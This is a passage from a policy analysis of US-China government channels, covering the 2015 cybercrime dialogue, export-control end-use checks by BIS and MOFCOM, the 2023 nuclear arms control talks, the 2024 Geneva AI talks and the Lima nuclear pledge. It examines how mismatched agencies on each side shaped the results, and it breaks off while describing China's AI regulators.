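The first meeting took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Johnson brought officials from their own departments, the State Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. Guo's delegation came from Meng's Party commission, the State Internet Information Office (another name for the Cyberspace Administration), and the ministries of public security, state security, justice, foreign affairs, and industry and information technology. The US Justice Department published both lists in *First U.S.-China High-Level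 Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Neither list includes a defence ministry or the PLA.

| Round | Leads | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1 December 2015 | Lynch and Johnson; Guo | Guidelines for requesting and giving help; plans for a joint exercise and a hotline |
| Beijing, 14 June 2016 | Under Secretary Suzanne Spaulding of Homeland Security, with the Justice Department; Guo | Rules for the hotline; exchange of malicious software samples; plan against business email fraud |
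| Washington, 7 December 2016 | Lynch and Johnson; Guo | Launch of the hotline; continued status reports on individual cases; renewed promise on commercial theft |
| Washington, 4 October 2017, under a new name | Attorney General Jeff Sessions and Acting Secretary Elaine Duke; Guo | Renewed promise on commercial theft; work on drugs, fugitives and illegal immigration |

Much of this was ordinary police work, and the two sides did it well. In April 2016 officials held a joint exercise using hypothetical incidents, and that August network specialists held a seminar in China. Investigators exchanged information on child pornography, fraud and the online sale of guns and drugs. The joint summary of the third round, *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), mentions a regular "Status Report" on cases, which let each government see whether the other was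 responding, something Painter and Dai had never had.

Lynch and Johnson cancelled their trip to the Beijing round after the mass shooting in Orlando. The Diplomat (2016) reported that this left Spaulding, an under secretary, co-chairing with a state councillor. The gap in rank was larger than the one between Lloyd Austin and the Chinese generals he wanted to call in 2021. The two sides still settled the rules for the hotline at the meeting.

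The presidents ordered the hotline in September 2015, and it was running by August 2016, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. It was meant for following up on requests that had gone wrong, not for military crises. Neither government seems to have published an account of a serious incident that the hotline helped resolve.

At the third round, at the end of 2016, the two sides recommended holding the dialogue once a year instead of twice. Rice met Guo afterwards and stressed "the importance of fully adhering" to the 2015 commitments, according to the *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). She and both American co-chairs left office six weeks later. The Trump administration folded the dialogue into a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and apparently did not meet again.

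### The experts' group on norms

Diplomats again led the group on norms, which met in May 2016. Painter led for the United States and Wang Qun, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, led for China. Defense Daily lists both the US Defense Department and the Chinese Defence Ministry among the participants, so this was the only one of the 2015 channels in which the two defence establishments formally took part. The Chinese Defence Ministry could not speak for the PLA's hackers, but its officials could at least have taken a message back to the PLA.

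The group was supposed to meet twice a year, but there is no sign of a second meeting. In *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, his 2022 testimony to a congressional commission, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations said the two countries still disagreed about how international law applies to cyberspace and whether industrial espionage is legitimate. Painter and Dai had faced almost the same disagreements nine years earlier. Separating the police work from the argument over norms let the police work proceed, but it left military hacking to the weakest of the forums.

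### Whether the thefts stopped

Within days of the summit, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that he was somewhat sceptical of the agreement. It included no inspections, so most of the public evidence on compliance comes from security firms, which see intrusions on their customers' networks.

In June 2016 FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in support of Chinese state interests. Its data went back to early 2013 and included 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them on American networks. Intrusions by China-based groups had fallen by 90% in two years, according to a Reuters story on the study, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (Fortune, 2016). In April 2017 Alperovitch told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese hacking of American companies had dropped by more than 90% in a year and a half. The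 two figures cover different periods and different customers, so they don't directly confirm each other.

The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with the decline in intrusions. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit, which the firm thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. Thirteen groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

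FireEye offered several other explanations for the decline. Xi was cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain, and he was bringing the armed forces' scattered hacking units under central control. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and Washington had turned to indictments and threats of sanctions. The crackdown and the exposure both began before the decline, and the indictment of the five officers came almost exactly when it started. The PLA reorganised its cyber forces at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline, although this may have helped to keep the numbers down. The indictment ended the diplomats' channel, but it quite possibly did more to reduce theft than the channel had.

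The hackers may also have become better at hiding. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that attacks had become more targeted and more skilful, and that they should be measured by the damage to American economic interests rather than by their number. A count of intrusions also leaves out their purpose. FireEye described a group that collected files on navigation software at an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so whether this broke the promise depended on who in China received the files, which FireEye could not see.

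On 22 March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, issued a report finding that China was still conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, a memorandum by Morrison for the Senate's finance committee, also addressed China's compliance. In December the Justice Department indicted two members of a hacking group known as APT10, and American officials said the group's activity violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusations. The administration had an interest in finding a breach because the trade report was the legal basis for tariffs, but the indictment described specific intrusions and victims.

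### From the PLA to the Ministry of State Security

The defendants in 2014 were army officers. Prosecutors said that the two men charged in 2018 had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The Council on Foreign Relations had already reported that much of the responsibility for industrial espionage had moved from the PLA to that ministry.

This suggests that the deal failed simply because the Americans made it with China's police while China's spies kept hacking. That explanation is partly right. The Ministry of State Security is a separate ministry with its own chain of command, and Guo did not run it. He could promise to answer an FBI request about an email fraudster, but not that another ministry's hackers would leave an American company alone. If the FBI's evidence pointed to those hackers, his police were very unlikely to arrest them.

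The Ministry of State Security did take part. Its officials came to Washington with Meng, the two presidents named it as a participant, and it sent people to the first round. The dialogue, though, had no Chinese lead who could answer for the ministry. Meng came much closer to being that person because his commission oversaw both the police and State Security, but he negotiated the promise and left Guo to carry it out. Guo, the Americans' regular counterpart, gained authority over both ministries when he succeeded Meng as head of the commission in the autumn of 2017, a few weeks after the dialogue's last meeting.

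The word "moved" may also overstate what happened. The 2018 indictment dates APT10's hacking back to 2006, long before any agreement, so the ministry did not simply inherit the work from the army. More likely, the PLA's share of the hacking shrank as Xi reorganised the army, while the ministry continued or expanded its own. This could have been a deliberate way around the promise, or a tidier division of labour that Xi wanted anyway. Burke adds two possible explanations unrelated to agencies. Xi may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office, and Chinese leaders may have treated stealing technology with military uses as a national security matter.

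The law enforcement pairing worked better than the diplomatic one for everything that police and network defenders could do themselves, such as exchanging evidence, tracking cases and setting up a telephone line. It survived a change of president, but only for one meeting. It had no control over the intelligence services, whose conduct the main promise covered. An AI dialogue could easily have the same problem. Regulators on both sides might exchange test results and incident reports for years without being able to say anything reliable about how their armed forces or intelligence agencies were using the same models.

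## Export control checks and nuclear arms control talks, 2004 to 2024

The cyber talks involved so many agencies that it is hard to say which pairing caused the problems. Two other channels are simpler. On export controls, the US Department of Commerce has dealt for more than twenty years with China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which has a similar mandate and real power over companies. On nuclear arms control, two diplomatic offices of similar rank met in November 2023, but neither commanded the weapons they discussed.

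### How an end-use check works

Many American goods, such as machine tools and advanced chips, have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export and often attaches conditions to a sale. Once the goods reach a factory in China, BIS needs someone to inspect them there. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* defines this visit, called an end-use check, as an on-site verification that a foreign party is a reliable recipient and is complying with the conditions.

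BIS analysts start by searching shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers. They pass a case to an export control officer, a BIS employee posted abroad, and BIS asks the host government for access. In China, MOFCOM has to agree and arrange the visit. The officer then goes to the buyer's premises to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. Finally, an analyst rates the check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. (BIS also makes some visits before it grants a licence, to confirm that the buyer is genuine.)

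"Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. The buyer may have refused to cooperate or the goods may have disappeared, but an honest buyer can get the same rating if its government never lets the officer in.

For many controlled items worth more than $50,000, the American exporter must ask the Chinese importer to obtain a statement from MOFCOM about the end user. The ministry therefore helps vouch for the buyer before the sale and later decides whether an American may visit the buyer.

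### The 2004 understanding

For years Chinese officials frustrated American teams trying to confirm that computers sold for civilian use had not gone to the military. In April 2004 the two commerce ministries reached an understanding on procedures for these checks at a high-level trade meeting, whose chairs included Commerce Secretary Don Evans and Vice Premier Wu Yi. According to *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), a US government summary of the meeting, the understanding set out how visits would take place and how the two sides would consult when problems arose.

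The understanding worked at first. Kenneth Juster, the under secretary who ran BIS, told reporters that October that his teams were visiting on schedule "without any resistance" and had found no diverted goods, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In a speech the same day, he said BIS could be more flexible with licences for countries that gave it access, but not for those that refused. In April 2006, the two ministries still called full implementation of the understanding essential to high-technology trade (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

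The terms gave MOFCOM a lot of control. Every check needed the Chinese government's consent, and the agreement allowed only one full-time export control officer in the country, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of a report by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. (By January 2024 BIS listed two officers in Beijing.) McCaul's report gave an average of 55 checks a year between 2016 and 2021, when roughly 4,000 licences were active. The report was hostile to BIS, which McCaul accused of allowing an almost unrestricted flow of technology to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). But former BIS officials made similar complaints about MOFCOM. One of them, Nazak Nikakhtar, told the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry sometimes gave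 her colleagues only half a day to complete a check.

The checks then stopped. Kurland (2024), the senior career official in export enforcement, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* that by October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed one for more than two years. China severely restricted travel during the pandemic in that period, so obstruction may not have been the only cause.

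### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the day BIS announced sweeping controls on advanced chips for China, its head of enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, set deadlines for end-use checks. Once BIS requests a check, the host government has 60 days to make it possible. If the government does not, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List, which brings more paperwork and ends exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days without a successful check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist. Suppliers generally need a licence to send a company on that list anything covered by American export rules, even ordinary goods.

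Unusually, the policy can punish a company for something its government did. BIS's description of the trigger includes a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). BIS could not compel MOFCOM to cooperate, so it threatened the companies that MOFCOM exists to help. It added 31 Chinese entities to the Unverified List that day and removed nine, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The 31 included Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-owned company and China's largest maker of the flash memory used for data storage.

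MOFCOM responded quickly. On 6 December, Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said "We are seeing better behavior" but would not say whether BIS had completed any checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). A law firm's alert, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, reports that BIS removed 27 companies from the Unverified List later that month after verifying them, but does not specify how many were Chinese. At the same time, BIS added YMTC to the Entity List on national security and foreign policy grounds.

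BIS completed more than 90 checks in China in the first seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and more than 130 in the first year, according to Kurland, who directly credited the policy. Axelrod was still praising Chinese cooperation in September 2024, although The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement from the end of China's coronavirus lockdowns. Reopening must have helped, because officers could hardly inspect factories in cities that were closed. But Estevez noticed the change in MOFCOM's attitude while most of the restrictions were still in force, so the threat to the companies was probably the main reason for the improvement.

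Some of the remaining failures were BIS's own. U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 62 shipments for such a check in the fiscal year 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. Even in 2023 that was about one export in 8,000, although most of those exports were presumably harmless. (These figures include Hong Kong and checks that BIS planned but never made, so they are not comparable with Kurland's 130.)

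Of the 642 checks BIS selected over five years, 99 were still open in its database at the time of the audit. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Another 13 had gone badly, but analysts had not added the Chinese party to the watch list that flags future licence applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the database could not send reminders. Cooperation from MOFCOM could not have fixed these problems within BIS.

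Compliance can depend on the agency that implements an agreement, as it did with the export control checks. Even if Xi had promised to allow inspections, a MOFCOM official would still have had to agree to a date. The same would apply to an AI agreement that let American inspectors see how a Chinese data centre was using its chips. The negotiators would need to know which Chinese agency could grant access and what it would lose by refusing.

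### The 2023 exchange between the two commerce ministries

On 28 August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, agreed in Beijing to launch an "export control enforcement information exchange". Axelrod led the American side at its first meeting the next day, at MOFCOM's offices. The Commerce Department and MOFCOM were closely matched, since both write export control rules, grant licences and penalise companies, and their officials know the technical details.

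The two governments gave them very little to do, however. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the exchange as a platform to "reduce misunderstanding of US national security policies", whereas MOFCOM described it as a way for each side to explain its own system, according to a statement quoted in Asia News Network's *US and China to discuss export controls*. Raimondo told reporters that the United States was "not compromising or negotiating in matters of national security", PBS reported. During the visit, the Americans set out what they expected from end-use checks and refused Chinese requests to ease controls on advanced technology, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

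MOFCOM was therefore dealing with the American agency that had power over the export controls, but BIS had come to explain them, not to change them. That was a policy decision, and a different counterpart would not have changed it. BIS did benefit, because it could raise the checks directly with the ministry that arranged them.

Each agency also administered restrictions against the other country's companies. By January 2024 the Entity List included nearly 800 Chinese parties, more than 300 of them added since 2020. MOFCOM began more slowly, adding two foreign entities to its "unreliable entity list" in 2023 and three in 2024, then 76 in 2025, according to JD Supra's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*. In 2025 both agencies extended their restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. After the two governments reached an understanding,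 the agencies suspended much of this, BIS for one year, according to the consulting firm AlixPartners.

The truce did not end the retaliation. In June 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including drone makers and two rare earth producers, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). MOFCOM said it was responding to an American decision to add more Chinese firms to a list of companies linked to China's military. The Pentagon keeps that list, so BIS could not have offered to shorten it. The 2023 exchange may have improved mutual understanding, but it does not seem to have restrained either side much.

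### The arms control talks of November 2023

On 6 November 2023, Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, met with Sun Xiaobo in Washington. Sun was the director-general of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also coordinates the ministry's work on AI. These were the two countries' first formal nuclear arms control talks in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*.

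Stewart asked for more openness about China's fast-growing nuclear forces and for serious discussion of practical ways to reduce the risk of conflict, both nuclear and in outer space. The State Department called the talks candid but said it wanted China to be more forthcoming in many areas, according to Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), lists broader subjects, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, and export controls. Diplomats can discuss all of these without describing China's missiles.

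Nine days later Biden and Xi agreed that working-level consultations on arms control should continue, according to a White House account in Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. The consultations did not continue, and in January 2024 a White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction". In April Stewart's bureau was still trying to start consultations on the subject, according to Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024).

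Sun could not speak for China's nuclear forces, which belong to the PLA. He could explain official policy and take questions home. He probably did not know how many warheads China planned to build or how quickly its crews could launch, and he had no authority to promise warning of a missile test. Stewart did not command any weapons either, but her bureau's job was to negotiate arms control agreements and make sure the parties kept to them. The interagency process also let her bring a position the Pentagon had already accepted.

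This shows how a negotiating agency can lack both the knowledge and the power to bargain. A Chinese general might not have said more, however. Beijing has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their much larger arsenals, and it keeps the size of its own arsenal secret as part of its strategy. That gives it good reason to send a diplomat who knows little about the arsenal, so the mismatch may have been partly a result of China's reluctance.

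### The suspension of July 2024 and the talks since

On 17 July 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China had decided to "hold off" on discussing a new round of arms control talks (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). Lin blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had damaged mutual trust and China's core interests. Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024) adds that he left open further communication on the basis of mutual respect. Stewart's bureau does not decide on arms sales, so it could not offer to limit them in exchange for new talks.

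Gregory Kulacki, an East Asia specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, doubts that arms sales were the only reason for the suspension. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) points to the rest of Lin's answer and to the disappointing results of earlier talks between experts, official and unofficial. His view is plausible, because China had not taken up the American proposals in the eight months before the suspension, and the talks had produced so little that Beijing lost almost nothing by suspending them.

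No formal bilateral round has followed, but contacts resumed quietly in 2026, when officials met on the sidelines of international gatherings to discuss an American allegation that China had carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. In early October CNN reported that the two governments had considered visits to each other's nuclear sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Such visits would need the consent of the agencies that run the sites, which in the United States is the National Nuclear Security Administration, not the State Department.

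Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported that on 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington said consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions and respected China's key interests. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks. But in his own statement Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut their larger arsenals first, which may mean that Beijing is willing to discuss more than it was in 2023.

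## The first government AI talks, Geneva 2024

On 15 November 2023, nine days after the arms control talks in Washington, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would also hold talks on AI. The two sides described the agreement differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes the talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among several areas of cooperation and does not mention risk. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's legitimate interests.

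According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, American officials had sought a pledge at Woodside to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, or at least a formal dialogue on the subject. They got neither, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would instead keep discussing the issue with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat.

In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold the AI talks, Martina and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. On the eve of the meeting, a senior American official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and ruled out any technical collaboration. Officials expected no concrete results, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. They planned to exchange views on technical risks and raise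 their concerns about the Chinese military's use of AI.

### The two delegations

The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government published a list of the agencies present, and the two lists agree.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC); Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
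| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST); National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC); Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC); Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Defence bodies listed | None | None |

RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, describes both teams as mid-level officials, so rank was not much of a problem. But the Chinese delegation had no defence officials, so the Americans had to raise their concerns about the PLA with people who could only pass them on.

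The Chinese delegation had more formal power over AI companies than the American one. The CAC decides which generative AI services may open to the Chinese public. Nobody on the American side could stop an American company from releasing a model at home, because the US government relied on voluntary commitments and an executive order. Congress had passed no law regulating AI, and the order might not outlast the November election. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, wrote after the meeting that the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence in Washington's intention or ability to regulate AI. Beijing therefore had grounds for a complaint similar to the one American commentators usually make about Geneva, that China failed to send the right people.

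Commentators also disagree about how much the Americans knew. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) says, as Singer does, that the US sent technical experts, and it calls the meeting a "mismatch". The Asia Society analysis counts the Americans as generalists. The published lists name only the three leads, so they don't settle the question. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "technical". Chhabra and Center both worked full-time on technology policy, which made them specialists compared with the head of a regional department, but not compared with an engineer who tests models. Commerce may have sent such engineers from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which it housed, or export control officials from BIS, but neither government has specified which. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had begun classified tests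 of one company's models for nuclear risks that April, was not on the list.

### Two accounts of one meeting

In their official summaries of the meeting, the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and Beijing called it in-depth, professional and constructive. The Chinese summary first appeared on the social media account of Yang's department, and Geopolitechs published a translation.

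The Americans described the subject of the talks as each country's approach to AI safety and risk management. The Chinese also listed the technology's risks, but added global governance and "other issues of mutual concern", which could cover almost any topic.

Both governments raised AI's benefits for development. Washington stressed using AI for sustainable development in rich and poor countries, provided the systems were "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Beijing mentioned the steps each country was taking to use AI to help its economy and society.

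China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and spoke of a global framework and standards. The United States wrote only of building a global consensus and did not mention the UN. The difference was smaller in practice, since by November each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly.

The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not define misuse. Geopolitechs took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, although the officials who briefed reporters beforehand had talked about military and national security uses. The Chinese protested against American restrictions and pressure on China's AI industry. Neither government mentioned the other's complaint in its readout.

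In its readout, the United States affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. According to the Chinese readout, both sides recommitted to what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Neither readout includes a date for another meeting, a list of tasks or a contact point.

MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Neither readout supports this, although the Americans had planned to raise the subject. Their claim that the talks drifted into politics and trade is better supported. Chinese commentators blamed the Americans for that drift. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took the American briefing before the meeting as a sign that hardliners in Washington would not change their approach. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported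 that the Biden administration was considering adding export restrictions on the most advanced AI models to those on chips.

### Why Beijing sent a regional desk

The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control handles international negotiations on AI, but Beijing gave the lead to the department responsible for relations with the United States, Canada and the Pacific.

Geopolitechs concluded that China saw the talks mainly as part of its relations with Washington, as it had earlier climate talks, and that AI safety came second. On this reading, the meeting was mainly meant to show that the two countries could still cooperate on something. The Chinese readout fits this well, since it ends with the consensus between the two presidents. In a China Daily commentary, *Keeping the genie bottled*, Sun and Zhang (2024) likewise present the meeting as a way to carry out what the leaders had agreed.

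Singer thinks the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. That suggests a less friendly reading of China's choice of department, since one that deals with every dispute between the two countries would have suited that purpose. Yang's team did protest about the restrictions, but this is weak evidence for that reading. Protesting takes little effort, and Chinese officials at every level were raising export controls with Americans at the time, so the arms control department would very probably have done the same.

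The Asia Society analysis is more cautious, noting that arms controllers did not run the American side either. It treats a government's choice of department as a sign of how it understands the problem. By that measure, neither government regarded AI as an arms control matter. Beijing also had a practical reason to keep AI away from its arms control department. That department had faced American requests for openness about nuclear weapons the previous November, and putting it in charge of AI would have invited similar requests about military AI.

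The North American department may also have led the talks because somebody had to coordinate six Chinese organisations and follow up on a presidential summit, and it does this kind of work routinely. We can infer from its role who was organising the talks, but much less about what the other five bodies might have contributed. The first explanation, that Beijing was managing the relationship, still seems strongest because it accounts for both the department's lead and the readout without assuming a plan to trade safety for chips.

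### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' readouts, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints together, use that phrase. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that the leaders stressed developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which the Chinese readout omits.

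The Lima commitment is narrower than the one the United States made on its own in 2022, which was to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. It would allow an AI system to analyse warning data and advise a leader to launch, as long as the leader made the choice.

Even so, the promise took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He explains that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to depart visibly from Moscow's position to agree. Other governments had been wary too. The United States included a similar promise in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it that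 November so that more countries would sign.

Neither government has named the negotiators. The most likely pair is Sullivan and Wang, since Woodside had left the subject with them. The Geneva delegations are less likely. Sullivan describes the Geneva meeting separately from the year of negotiation, and a senior American official declined beforehand to comment on whether the two sides might make such a pledge there. The arms control talks were another possible channel, but China had suspended them in July. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) lists Wang as a Politburo member, foreign minister and director of the Party's foreign affairs office. None of these posts let him commit China's nuclear forces, but he had the standing to take the proposal to Xi, who could commit them.

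The presidents did not publicly assign anyone to carry out the statement. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* refers to a working group on nuclear command in 2024, but neither readout mentions one. The United States had little to carry out, because its existing policy already went further. In China, nothing public shows whether the CMC issued an order. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this hardly matters, because each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and was negotiating only over when and where to announce it. That is probably right about the decision to launch, but a country's own reasons would not be enough to hold it to a promise it was tempted to break.

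A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump, who had just won the election, would implement the agreement. "No, obviously not," Sullivan replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

### Why there was no second round

Sullivan concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Neither readout lists those areas. Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing in late August 2024 and agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time" and a video call between theatre commanders, according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. The commanders spoke within two weeks, but the second AI round had not taken place when Biden left office almost five months after the meeting.

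Neither government seems to have explained the delay. Beijing had an obvious reason to wait for the US election, and it had little to gain from another meeting at which Washington would not discuss export controls. A general freeze in relations does not explain the delay, since two commanders held a first call in September.

RSIS warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and Trump's officials did not continue them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the officials were lukewarm about restarting a safety dialogue, and dealings between the two countries over AI centred on chips and computing power.

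The Asia Society analysis instead argues that the channel did not survive the transition "primarily" because it was run by generalist diplomats and NSC staff rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. This is clearly true in part. Chhabra's job was a political appointment, Center held his only in an acting capacity, and the envoy's post disappeared. By September 2026 Center was a former diplomat, explaining his doubts about that month's Trump-Xi summit to NPR, the American public broadcaster (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon (2026), *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*). A permanent agency with its own staff and a meeting schedule would at least have left Beijing someone to contact. The military maritime talks have had both since 1998, and they have outlasted several presidents and repeated suspensions.

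But "primarily" is too strong. The same American team was in office for eight months after Geneva and held no second round, so the transition cannot fully explain why the talks stopped. Permanent institutions also offer less protection than the argument implies. Police and prosecutors with both expertise and authority ran the cybercrime dialogue, but it met only once under Trump. The AI Safety Institute survived the change of president under a new name, CAISI, but according to the Asia Society analysis itself, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts.

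Better staffing might have given a second meeting more to discuss, but whether to hold one was up to the White House and the Chinese leadership. When Trump and Xi agreed on a new AI dialogue in May 2026, the Treasury led the American side, though it had less background in AI than either of the offices that went to Geneva.

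## Chinese bodies with authority over AI

The Chinese delegation at Geneva included four domestic agencies with powers over AI: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). China has no general AI law, so each works from an existing mandate for something else, such as internet content or economic planning. The AI clause that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

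### The division of work since 2023

Before 2023 the two most important bodies were the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which was probably the lead author of the 2017 national AI plan, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which had written rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Regulators also cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. After ChatGPT's release, China's leaders saw how far their companies trailed American ones. According to Sheehan, the leaders reconsidered how to balance control against growth, and apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

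In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued its rules on generative AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that the final text was less restrictive than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and security. Since then, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has been listed directly after the CAC among the signatories of key AI regulations.

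In 2023 the government also created the National Data Administration, under the NDRC, and gave it some of the CAC's power over data. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

Several agencies now jointly issue most of China's important AI documents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to the Hunan government's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026). A Chinese negotiator who promised to change such a document would need the consent of at least three agencies, one of which exists to promote growth.

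### The Cyberspace Administration

The CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so it answers to the commission's current chair, Cai Qi, who holds a post Xi used to hold. According to the Asia Society analysis, this means that warnings about AI that start in the CAC are likely to reach the top leadership quickly. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

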